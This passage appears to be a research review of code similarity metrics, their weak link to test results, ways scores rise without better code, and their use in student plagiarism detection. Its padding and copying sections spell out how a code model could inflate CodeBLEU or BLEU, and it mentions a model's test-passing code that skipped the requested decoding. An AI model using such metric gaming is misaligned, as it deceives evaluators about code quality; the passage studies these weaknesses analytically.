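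But errors of this size are too small to explain the weak correlation. Suppose 8% of the passing answers are wrong, as in that sample, and that their similarity scores look like those of other wrong answers. The measured τ is then 0.92 times the true one, so a measured 0.40 corresponds to a true 0.43. Even if a third of the passing answers were wrong, the true value would be 0.60, and the metric would still misorder one pair in five. Wrong answers that pass the tests more likely resemble correct ones, in which case better tests would lower the correlation.

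Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that a few tests are usually enough. Running one random test per problem instead of all of them raised the pass rate of davinci-002 on English questions from 47.2% to 48.3%. This is weak evidence, since ODEX has only 1.8 tests per problem on average. Tests can also accept answers that a user would not want. When the model was asked to decode a string of hexadecimal digits, it wrote code that returned the decoded text without doing any decoding, and the code passed the test.

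The strongest evidence against relying on a few tests comes from *CodeScore*, which was trained to predict the results of many tests. On APPS-Eval, a dataset of competition problems whose original tests are few or poor, its predictions agreed with the full test results much better than the original tests' results did. This supports using more tests, or a model that has learned from them, but not BLEU or CodeBERTScore, since *CodeScore* also outperformed the similarity metrics.

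## Scores raised without better code: copying, padding and training on the metric

The studies described so far scored outputs that nobody had adapted to the metric. A score can also rise while the code gets no better. In the simplest case, which requires no trickery, a bug-repair system scores well by returning the buggy code unchanged.

### Returning the buggy code

The weakest repair system that Ren and colleagues tested had a BLEU of 90 and a CodeBLEU of 81, although the judges rated it 1.38 out of 5. The metric scores were probably high because a fix usually changes only a few tokens.

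Such scores follow from BLEU's formula. If a 50-token buggy function differs from its fix in one token near the middle, copying it unchanged gets a BLEU of 0.95. For the same one-token difference, the score rises with the function's length, reaching 0.97 at 100 tokens.

Several papers have scored unchanged copies of the input code. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), Microsoft's benchmark collection, has a baseline that copies the buggy Java function. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023) and *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) also have copying baselines. The 2022 paper introduced CodeReviewer, a model that revises code after a reviewer's comment. The copies never match the reference exactly.

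| Data | BLEU of the unchanged code | BLEU of trained models |
|---|---|---|
| *CodeXGLUE*, up to 50 tokens | 78.06 | 76.76 to 77.42 |
| *CodeXGLUE*, 51 to 100 tokens | 90.91 | 72.08 to 91.07 |
| *Program Repair with Minimal Edits* | 90.80 | 88.67 |
| CodeReviewer's data | 58.75 | 77.03 to 82.61 |

On the shorter *CodeXGLUE* functions, copying the buggy code unchanged scores higher than all three trained models, though the best of them fixes 16% of the bugs exactly. On the longer functions, only one model scores higher than copying, by 0.16 points. Ren and colleagues took their functions from the same collection of Java fixes but had no copying baseline. If their sample came from the longer functions, their weakest system probably scored slightly lower than copying would have.

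Copying the input can score higher than trying to repair it, because a failed repair can score lower than the unchanged code. Suppose the unchanged code has a BLEU of 0.95 on every function. A system that fixes half the functions perfectly and garbles the other half, with a BLEU of 0.85 on those, averages 0.925, so choosing by BLEU would favor a system that fixes nothing.

Working code can also get a low similarity score. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits* tested a method that looks up a known correct program for the same task. Its answers always pass the tests, but their average edit distance is 37.5, compared with 10.8 for real pairs of buggy and fixed programs. Most of these working programs would therefore lose points on a similarity metric.

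*Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) warns that copying the buggy code can raise both BLEU and CodeBLEU without producing a single exact match. If the bug is a wrong operator, the copy gets full syntax and data-flow scores in CodeBLEU, because neither score takes operators into account.

A copying baseline takes almost no computation, and repair scores are hard to interpret without one. But *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of research on automated code review, found that none of the papers it covered on revising code had included one. It concluded that their BLEU scores of 70 to 80 show only that the models perform about equally.

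### Scoring only the changes

*Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric for edits that removes the shared code before scoring. It uses the original O, the reference A and the candidate B.

1. Find the longest common subsequence of O, A and B, which is the longest series of tokens that occurs in all three in the same order, with gaps allowed.
2. Delete it from each text.
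3. Compare what remains with SARI, a metric from text simplification.

SARI = (F_add + F_keep + P_del) / 3

F_add is the F1 score of the n-grams the candidate adds to the original, compared with those the reference adds. F_keep is the same score for the n-grams that stay, and P_del is the share of the candidate's deletions that the reference also makes. All three are averages over n-grams of one to four tokens. Finding the exact common subsequence of three long texts is slow, so the released version approximates it with three two-way comparisons.

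If the buggy original is `return sum(x) * len(x)` and the reference is `return sum(x) / len(x)`, the deletion leaves only `*` from the original and `/` from the reference. A system that changes nothing is also left with `*`. It adds nothing, deletes nothing and keeps the one token it should have removed, so its Excision Score is 0, while its BLEU score is 0.66. SARI without the deletion step can give such a system up to a third of the maximum score, because it counts all the unchanged code as correctly kept.

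Excision solves the copying problem, but its formula has two weaknesses. A system that replaces `*` with `-` gets credit for deleting the right token, although its answer is still wrong. The correct `return statistics.mean(x)` scores close to zero because the metric uses a single reference, and this solution adds tokens that the reference does not and deletes several that the reference keeps.

Gruzinov and colleagues tested the metric on two sets of editing tasks with unit tests. HumanEvalFix has 984 buggy programs in six languages, and CanItEdit has Python programs with instructions for changing them. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, made three attempts at each task, producing 26,568 outputs on HumanEvalFix and 2,835 on CanItEdit. The team computed the Pearson correlation between each score and whether the output passed the tests. They then repeated this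 on the same outputs after adding an identical block of 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of all three texts, which reduced the share of code that the reference fix changes from 5% to 0.5%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Correlation with passing, HumanEvalFix | As published | With the shared block |
|---|---|---|
| Excision Score, by token | 0.643 | unchanged |
| Excision Score, by line | 0.599 | unchanged |
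| SARI | 0.572 | 0.549 |
| BLEU | 0.505–0.520 | 0.439–0.451 |
| Edit similarity | 0.505–0.520 | 0.391–0.403 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.494–0.510 | 0.457–0.471 |
| chrF | 0.480–0.494 | 0.431–0.444 |

The random block is artificial, but the proportion is realistic, since a one-line fix in a 200-line file also changes 0.5% of the file. The drop in the second column means that BLEU's success on a repair benchmark depends partly on the programs being short.

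The improvement doesn't carry over to every editing task. On CanItEdit, where the reference changes about 21% of the code, mostly by adding to it, the differences between the metrics were not significant. Even on HumanEvalFix, a correlation of 0.643 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in test results. BLEU accounts for about 26%, far more than similarity scores do when models write code from scratch, probably because a small bug often has just one natural fix.

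Gruzinov and colleagues point out that rescaling a whole dataset's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 would not help, because Pearson's r stays the same. Subtracting each task's own copying score would change the ranking and might be an easier alternative to excision, but they didn't test it.

### Padding

Copying exploits code that the input and the reference share, and padding exploits how a metric counts extra code. The figures here are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment.

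CodeBLEU's syntax and data-flow terms divide the number of matches by the number of items in the reference, so neither accounts for the candidate's length. Together they make up 80% of the score with the recommended weights. Suppose a model answers the averaging task with `return max(x)`, which is wrong, and then writes the reference solution on the next line. Python stops at the first `return`, so the program still returns the maximum.

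| | `return max(x)` | The same, followed by `return sum(x) / len(x)` |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0.63 |
| BLEU_weight | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Match_ast | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Match_df | 0 | 1.00 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.15 | 0.87 |

The correct `return statistics.mean(x)` scores at most 0.15 with either set of weights. A model could therefore raise its score by listing several solutions, so that one is more likely to match the reference.

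The syntax term loses one subtree out of seven here, the one for the whole program, because extra code changes every subtree that encloses it. Adding more code at the end does not lower the term any further. The candidate's CodeBLEU with the recommended weights cannot fall below 0.74, however many lines are added.

BLEU penalises extra code through its precision, but the penalty depends on the amount of extra code, not on what it does. If a candidate copies a 100-token reference and adds `os.remove(path)` at the end, its BLEU is 0.94, and six tokens of harmless logging would lower the score by the same amount.

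Padding can raise the BLEU score of a candidate that is too short. A candidate consisting of only the first 50 tokens of a 100-token reference has perfect precision, but the brevity penalty reduces its BLEU to 0.37. Adding 50 tokens of nonsense roughly halves the precision but removes the penalty, so BLEU rises to 0.49.

CodeBERTScore's F3 weights recall more heavily than precision, and padding hardly affects recall. With a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.8, F3 is 0.98 and F1 is 0.89. Padding also lowers precision slowly, because even unrelated tokens have fairly high similarities. If half of a candidate is padding with an average best match of 0.7 and the rest matches perfectly, precision is 0.85 and F3 is still 0.98. The real loss would be a little larger, since the extra code also changes the vectors of the tokens around it. Zhou and colleagues used F3 to compare the metric with test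 results and F1 to compare it with programmers' ratings.

Some experimental evidence suggests that padding can lower a score. *ReCode* (2022), a robustness benchmark for code generation models, used CodeBLEU's two structural terms to check rewrites that should not change what a program does. The syntax score was above 0.9 for 77% of the rewrites, and the data-flow score was above 0.9 for 89%. Inserting dead code, which never runs, was among the rewrites with lower scores because it added conditions, loops and variables. A new variable in the middle of a program can shift the numbering of every variable after it, which padding at the end avoids.

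### Training on similarity

Padding would matter most if a model could learn to do it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. From about 2016, machine translation researchers trained models this way with BLEU as the reward. *CodeRL* (2022) describes this work but uses unit tests to reward code, because token similarity had shown a very low correlation with correctness.

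The most direct comparison is by Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard Python problems, with a different reward in each run. Two write code from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in over many steps.

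The similarity reward resembles CodeBLEU without being identical to it. It gives a weight of 0.3 to the overlap in runs of one to three tokens, with rare runs counting for more. The other 0.7 goes to syntax: how often each type of tree node and each parent–child pair occurs, plus the depth of the tree. Both parts are cosines between lists of counts, so unlike CodeBLEU's structural terms they do fall when a candidate contains a lot of unrelated code. (Writing the whole solution twice would barely change them, because a cosine compares proportions.)

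The table gives the percentage of problems solved before training, after training on similarity, and after training on test results.

| | HumanEval: before | Similarity | Tests | LiveCodeBench: before | Similarity | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 86.6 | 91.5 | 29.7 | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 | 68.9 | 59.1 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
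| Dream-Coder | 70.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 19.9 |

In 20 comparisons across all five of the study's benchmarks, the similarity reward raised the pass rate nine times and lowered it ten times, with an average change of −0.8 percentage points. Rewarding test results did only a little better, with 12 improvements and an average gain of 0.2 points. The best reward by this count was the score from Pylint, a tool that checks code for likely errors and poor style without running it. It improved 15 of the 20 pass rates, by 0.9 points on average.

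Most of these changes are small. Each run used a single random seed, and the drop for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval is three problems out of 164. DiffuCoder's result is harder to dismiss, since training on similarity cut its pass rate on LiveCodeBench almost in half while raising it on HumanEval. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the reward made the model better at problems like those it had trained on and worse at new ones.

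The similarity reward levelled off early in training and stayed well below its maximum. There was no sign of padding. The two left-to-right models tended to write shorter answers than under the simplest rewards, probably because the reference solutions are concise. Training on easy problems with the similarity reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval result from 88.4% to 90.9%, but training on medium ones raised it by only 0.6 points. Wrong answers to hard problems more often look like the reference, so similarity is a less useful training signal for them.

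Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, trained a model on a reward that combined CodeBLEU's data-flow match with unit tests, a syntax check and a code checker. The model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from solving 46.0% of the MBPP problems to 65.3%. They didn't train a version without the data-flow term, so its contribution is unknown, and the unit tests alone could explain much of the gain.

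Similarity rewards look better for fixing bugs in large software projects, where running the tests means building the whole project first. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to write *patches*, or lists of changes to existing files, and rewarded each patch for its similarity to the one a developer had written. This improved the model's repairs more than a stricter reward given only for exact matches, which was still close to zero on average at the end of training because the model almost never produced one. Comparing patches also leaves out most of the unchanged code, much as excision does.

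That result shows that graded similarity is better than exact match, which is a weak baseline. In *Satori-SWE*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to classify patches as correct or incorrect worked better as a reward than string similarity. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses both a text comparison and a language model's estimate of whether two patches mean the same thing. It also gives a reward of 0 to a patch that leaves the code unchanged and −1 to one that cannot be parsed. The first rule stops a model from earning reward by copying the original code, which seems wise for any similarity reward on repair tasks.

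*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such rewards, recommends relying on execution whenever tests exist. The experiments above mostly support this, though Pylint's results suggest that a reward that doesn't run tests need not compare the code with a reference either.

### Harmless rewrites and small breaking edits

A metric that measures behaviour should stay high when someone rewrites a program without changing what it does, and fall when a small edit breaks it. BLEU often does the reverse. For the reference `if a > b: return a`, the equivalent candidate `if b < a: return a` has a BLEU of 0 because no run of four tokens matches. The candidate `if a < b: return a` does the opposite of the reference but has a BLEU of 0.49. CodeBLEU's syntax term cannot correct this ranking, because all three programs have the same syntax tree once names and operators are removed.

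Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, tested this on a larger scale with a benchmark called SeqCoBench. They rewrote MBPP programs in four harmless ways: renaming variables, inserting dead code, swapping the sides of a comparison, and converting between `for` and `while` loops. For the breaking edits, they replaced an operator or a constant with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `True` with `False`. The test set has 1,860 harmless pairs, 850 pairs with a breaking edit and 1,705 pairs of unrelated programs.

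Each metric had to rank the harmless pairs above all the others. The measure is *average precision*, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and about 42 for a random one on this test set.

| Metric | Average precision |
|---|---|
| chrF | 55.3 |
| BERTScore | 54.9 |
| CodeBLEU | 50.7 |
| BLEU | 48.5 |
| CrystalBLEU | 48.4 |
| CodeBERTScore | 47.5 |

These results are worse than they look because spotting unrelated programs is easy. A metric that did so perfectly but guessed between harmless and breaking edits would score about 69. One that ranked every breaking edit first, then every harmless rewrite, then the unrelated programs, would score 47. BLEU, CrystalBLEU and CodeBERTScore are all within two points of 47. Scores that depend on how many tokens an edit changes would likely produce this ranking.

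The published score distributions are consistent with this, since pairs with different behaviour often scored above 0.9 and harmless rewrites often scored lower. The labels may contain some errors, because Maveli and colleagues did not check that the rewritten programs compile, but such errors are unlikely to produce so consistent a pattern. GPT-4o mini, asked only whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent, reached 83.7.

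## Finding copied student code, where similarity itself is the question

The equivalence test at the end of the previous section penalised metrics for giving a high score to a program with one changed operator. A plagiarism checker should score that program highly, because a student who copies a classmate's work and breaks it by changing an operator has still copied it. If the classmate wrote `return sum(x) / len(x)`, then `return sum(x) * len(x)` is suspicious and `return statistics.mean(x)` is not. Most similarity metrics also score the first of these higher than the second.

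Plagiarism detection means determining whether two texts share an origin, and shared text is direct evidence that they do. Having only one reference is also not a problem, because the checker compares a submission with the program it may have come from. Running the code would not help, since two students who independently solve an exercise correctly write programs that behave alike.

In April 2026, Ebrahim and Joy tested CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, RUBY, TSED and CodeBERTScore as plagiarism detectors against two established tools, JPlag and Dolos.

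### How JPlag and Dolos work

JPlag turns each program into a sequence of coarse tokens, such as "begin method", "assignment" and "call". Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, explain that the tokens leave out names, comments and the operators inside expressions. JPlag then covers as much of one sequence as it can with runs of at least nine tokens from the other:

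similarity = 2 × (length of the matching runs) / (length of A + length of B)

By these rules, the sum/len reference and its wrong version are identical, since each is a return and two calls.

Dolos parses the code, hides names, comments and the contents of strings, and writes the syntax tree out as a sequence of tokens. It converts each short run of tokens into a number, keeps a sample of these numbers as "fingerprints", and measures how many two programs share. Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* that moving blocks of code around does not affect this comparison.

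### The copied programs

The study used two collections of Java programs. Slobodkin and Sadovnikov (2023) built one of them, *ConPlag*, from accepted solutions to 21 problems on the contest site Codeforces, as described in *Towards a Dataset of Programming Contest Plagiarism in Java*. They discarded the 57% of pairs that a graph-based tool scored as least similar. One of the two researchers then labelled 1,700 of the rest by hand, finding 251 copied pairs and 660 independent ones. The other 789 were too ambiguous to label, so the dataset lacks the cases that an instructor would find hardest to judge.

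Contestants often paste in *template* code that they wrote before the contest, for example to read input quickly. ConPlag therefore comes in two versions, one with the templates and one from which Slobodkin and Sadovnikov removed most of them by hand.

The second collection, *IRPlag*, covers seven beginners' exercises, the simplest being to print "Welcome to Java" five times. For *Source Code Plagiarism Detection in Academia with Information Retrieval* (2019), Karnalim, Budi and colleagues asked nine teaching assistants to disguise copies of a given solution without seeing the task. Fifteen others solved the exercises independently. Karnalim and colleagues count 355 copies and 105 independent programs, while Ebrahim and Joy list 365 and 95, so ten independent programs may be mislabelled as copies.

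Both collections use a scale of disguise that Faidhi and Robinson proposed in 1987. A copy at one level may also contain changes from the levels below it.

| Level | What the copier changes | Example | Copied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | comments and layout | re-indent the file | 203 |
| L2 | names | `total` becomes `s` | 65 |
| L3 | declarations | add an unused variable | 87 |
| L4 | functions | move the division into a new method | 186 |
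| L5 | control structures | `while` in place of `for` | 193 |
| L6 | decision logic | recursion in place of a loop | 133 |

Ebrahim and Joy assigned the ConPlag levels themselves. The counts include each ConPlag pair twice, once per version.

Every metric was run on the original files and again after preprocessing, which removed comments, extra whitespace, and import and package lines. This shortened the average program by 12% to 20%. JPlag and Dolos do their own cleaning, so preprocessing doesn't change their scores, and comparing the metrics on preprocessed files is fairer.

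The main measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random copied pair scores higher than a random independent pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The study also reports average precision, which drops when independent pairs appear near the top of the ranking. Average precision depends heavily on how common copies are. A random ranking would score about 0.28 on ConPlag but 0.79 on IRPlag, where most pairs are copies, so an average precision of 0.91 on IRPlag is less impressive than it looks.

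### Dolos, CrystalBLEU and the rest

| AUROC | All pairs, no preprocessing | All pairs, preprocessed | ConPlag with templates | ConPlag without templates | IRPlag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolos | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.916 | 0.717 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.779 | 0.942 | 0.722 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.837 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| RUBY | 0.822 | 0.839 | 0.764 | 0.890 | 0.646 |
| JPlag | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.778 | 0.929 | 0.557 |
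| CodeBERTScore | – | – | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.657 |
| TSED | – | – | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.531 |

The last three columns are for preprocessed code. Without preprocessing, Dolos ranked the pairs best overall, and CrystalBLEU, CodeBLEU and RUBY all beat JPlag. CodeBERTScore and TSED came last. With preprocessing, CrystalBLEU scored 0.015 higher than Dolos (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.029). That interval is probably too narrow, because the 911 ConPlag pairs appear in the pool twice and make up 80% of it.

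The win over JPlag is weaker than it looks in the pooled figures. CodeBLEU and RUBY score below JPlag on both versions of ConPlag, and so does CrystalBLEU before preprocessing. JPlag loses overall because it does little better than guessing on IRPlag, and perhaps because pooling compares scores for contest programs with scores for tiny exercises, which an instructor never has to do.

JPlag's nine-token minimum probably explains its IRPlag result. Suppose two students each print "Welcome to Java" with five print statements. Under the rules in the original paper, both programs become the same ten tokens, so JPlag gives them a similarity of 100% even if neither student copied. If a student copies the program and adds an unused variable inside the method, the longest shared run has at most eight tokens, too few to count as a match, and the similarity drops to 0.

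Averaging the scores of CrystalBLEU, CodeBLEU and RUBY gave an AUROC of 0.882 after preprocessing, barely more than CrystalBLEU alone. Ebrahim and Joy chose these three because they had done well on the same data, so the gain may not carry over to other programs.

### What the filter removes

CrystalBLEU leaves the most common n-grams out of its count. Ebrahim and Joy credit its success to this removal of shared code, potentially including templates. The data fit the claim that removing shared code helps. On ConPlag without templates, CrystalBLEU scores 0.942 and CodeBLEU's plain BLEU term scores 0.756, although part of the gap may come from different tokenisers. On IRPlag the two are almost equal, at 0.722 and 0.718.

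The results don't support the claim that CrystalBLEU's filter removes templates. If it did, deleting them by hand would make little difference, but doing so raises CrystalBLEU's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.942, a larger gain than JPlag's or Dolos's. A template can run to hundreds of tokens and differs between contestants, so most of its n-grams are unlikely to be among the most frequent in a corpus. Dolos stays well ahead on the version with templates, which is closer to what a contest organiser would receive.

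CodeBLEU's syntax term does better alone than the full metric. On preprocessed ConPlag pairs, it reaches 0.802 with templates and 0.895 without them, compared with 0.750 and 0.834 for the full metric. Like Dolos, the syntax term compares syntax trees without names, and combining it with the other three terms lowers the result.

CodeBERTScore gave nearly all pairs a score above 0.99, whether copied or not. Many of the ConPlag programs with templates (743) also exceed its 512-token limit. Among the similarity metrics, CodeBERTScore agreed best with unit tests, while CrystalBLEU barely beat guessing on C++. Their ranking reverses for finding copied code, probably because CodeBERTScore's vectors make all programs look related and obscure the small, unusual details that reveal a copy.

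### Heavier disguise

The table shows AUROC by level after preprocessing.

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.834 | 0.794 | 0.767 |
| Dolos | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.938 | 0.842 | 0.790 | 0.690 |
| CodeBLEU | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| RUBY | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.946 | 0.776 | 0.745 | 0.677 |
| JPlag | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.887 | 0.739 | 0.650 | 0.514 |
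| CodeBERTScore | 0.916 | 0.678 | 0.673 | 0.592 | 0.600 | 0.504 |

Nearly every method finds copies with new comments, names or declarations, but all do much worse from L4 onward. CrystalBLEU compares names as they are, so renaming makes it somewhat less effective. At L2 its average precision is 0.774, compared with 0.842 for Dolos and 0.874 for CodeBLEU's syntax term, which both ignore names.

At L4, where copiers split and merge functions, Dolos has the best AUROC by a small margin and a clearer lead in average precision (0.544 to CrystalBLEU's 0.485). Its fingerprints match a block of code wherever the copier moves it. BLEU's n-grams also match anywhere in the program, a weakness that Tran and colleagues exploited by shuffling translations but an advantage when copiers rearrange code. Karnalim and colleagues had already seen this advantage on IRPlag, where counting shared runs of four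 tokens beat JPlag's matching algorithm by about 6% on average at L4 to L6, with the biggest gain at L4. Giving rare runs more weight made their results worse, because renaming a variable produces rare runs that don't match. CrystalBLEU's filter also shifts weight to rarer n-grams, so it could have the same problem.

At L6, CrystalBLEU scores highest and JPlag again performs at about chance level. A copier who rewrites the logic changes the syntax tree but may leave unusual names, constants and messages in place. CrystalBLEU counts these, while JPlag and Dolos discard most of them. Within CodeBLEU, the BLEU term likewise scores higher than the syntax term, at 0.747 compared with 0.630.

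The levels do not cleanly measure difficulty, however, because most L2 copies are short IRPlag programs, while 93% of the independent pairs are long contest programs. Before preprocessing, CodeBERTScore's AUROC at L2 was 0.453, worse than guessing, perhaps because its scores tend to rise with program length.

### Thresholds and false accusations

AUROC requires no cut-off, but an instructor needs one to decide which pairs to examine. Slobodkin and Sadovnikov tuned each tool's settings and cut-off on 230 ConPlag pairs and tested them on the other 681. On the version with templates, JPlag beat Dolos by 0.77 to 0.66 on an F-score that favours recall. Ebrahim and Joy had found the opposite order with default settings and no cut-off. Even the tuned JPlag had a precision of 0.66, so about one in three of the pairs it flagged was independent work.

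No single similarity cut-off suits every exercise. Maertens and colleagues say the right value depends on file length, class size, the language and the variety of possible solutions. Dolos therefore estimates a cut-off for each set of submissions from the similarity between each file and its nearest neighbour. The method assumes that honest work forms a cluster of low values and copies form a cluster of high ones, and it puts the initial cut-off where the curves for the two clusters cross. Slobodkin and Sadovnikov suggest measuring how well tools rank the pairs within each problem, since experts usually start with the most similar pairs and work down the list.

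Short exercises carry the greatest risk of false matches, because students working independently may all write the same program. Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on an exercise in multiplying permutations, which took 43 lines on average and had one natural structure. With a similarity cut-off of 50%, JPlag flagged four copied pairs and seven independent ones, and missed two copied pairs. It made no mistakes on the three longer exercises at the same cut-off.

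Heavily disguised copies can still be detected when the exercise is larger. In *Criminal Minds*, Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026) asked first-year students at two universities to disguise a working program of about 350 lines for the game Dots and Boxes. Of the 26 students who kept a log of their changes, 16 reported changes at L6 and 15 used a language model. JPlag scored 32 of the 35 copies above 26%, the highest similarity between any two of the independent originals. Only one copy was both correct and hard to detect. The poor results at L4 to L6 in Ebrahim and Joy's study may therefore be partly due to the short exercises and the templates, as well as the disguise. The volunteers were stronger than average students, so typical copies might be easier to find, though better language models could change that.

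Real classes also contain far fewer copies than these datasets. A class of 100 students has 4,950 pairs. If five are copies and a cut-off wrongly flags 1% of the others, the instructor gets about 49 false alarms along with at most five real cases. The instructor can therefore use a score to decide which pairs to examine more closely, but not as grounds for an accusation.

Ebrahim and Joy likewise recommend the metrics only for screening. They suggest preprocessing the code, ranking pairs with CrystalBLEU or a similarly strong method, and confirming suspicious pairs with a dedicated tool and a manual check. The manual check matters most for short exercises, because a second similarity tool will probably flag the same honest students. Instructors can also reduce the problem by setting exercises that students can reasonably solve in several ways.
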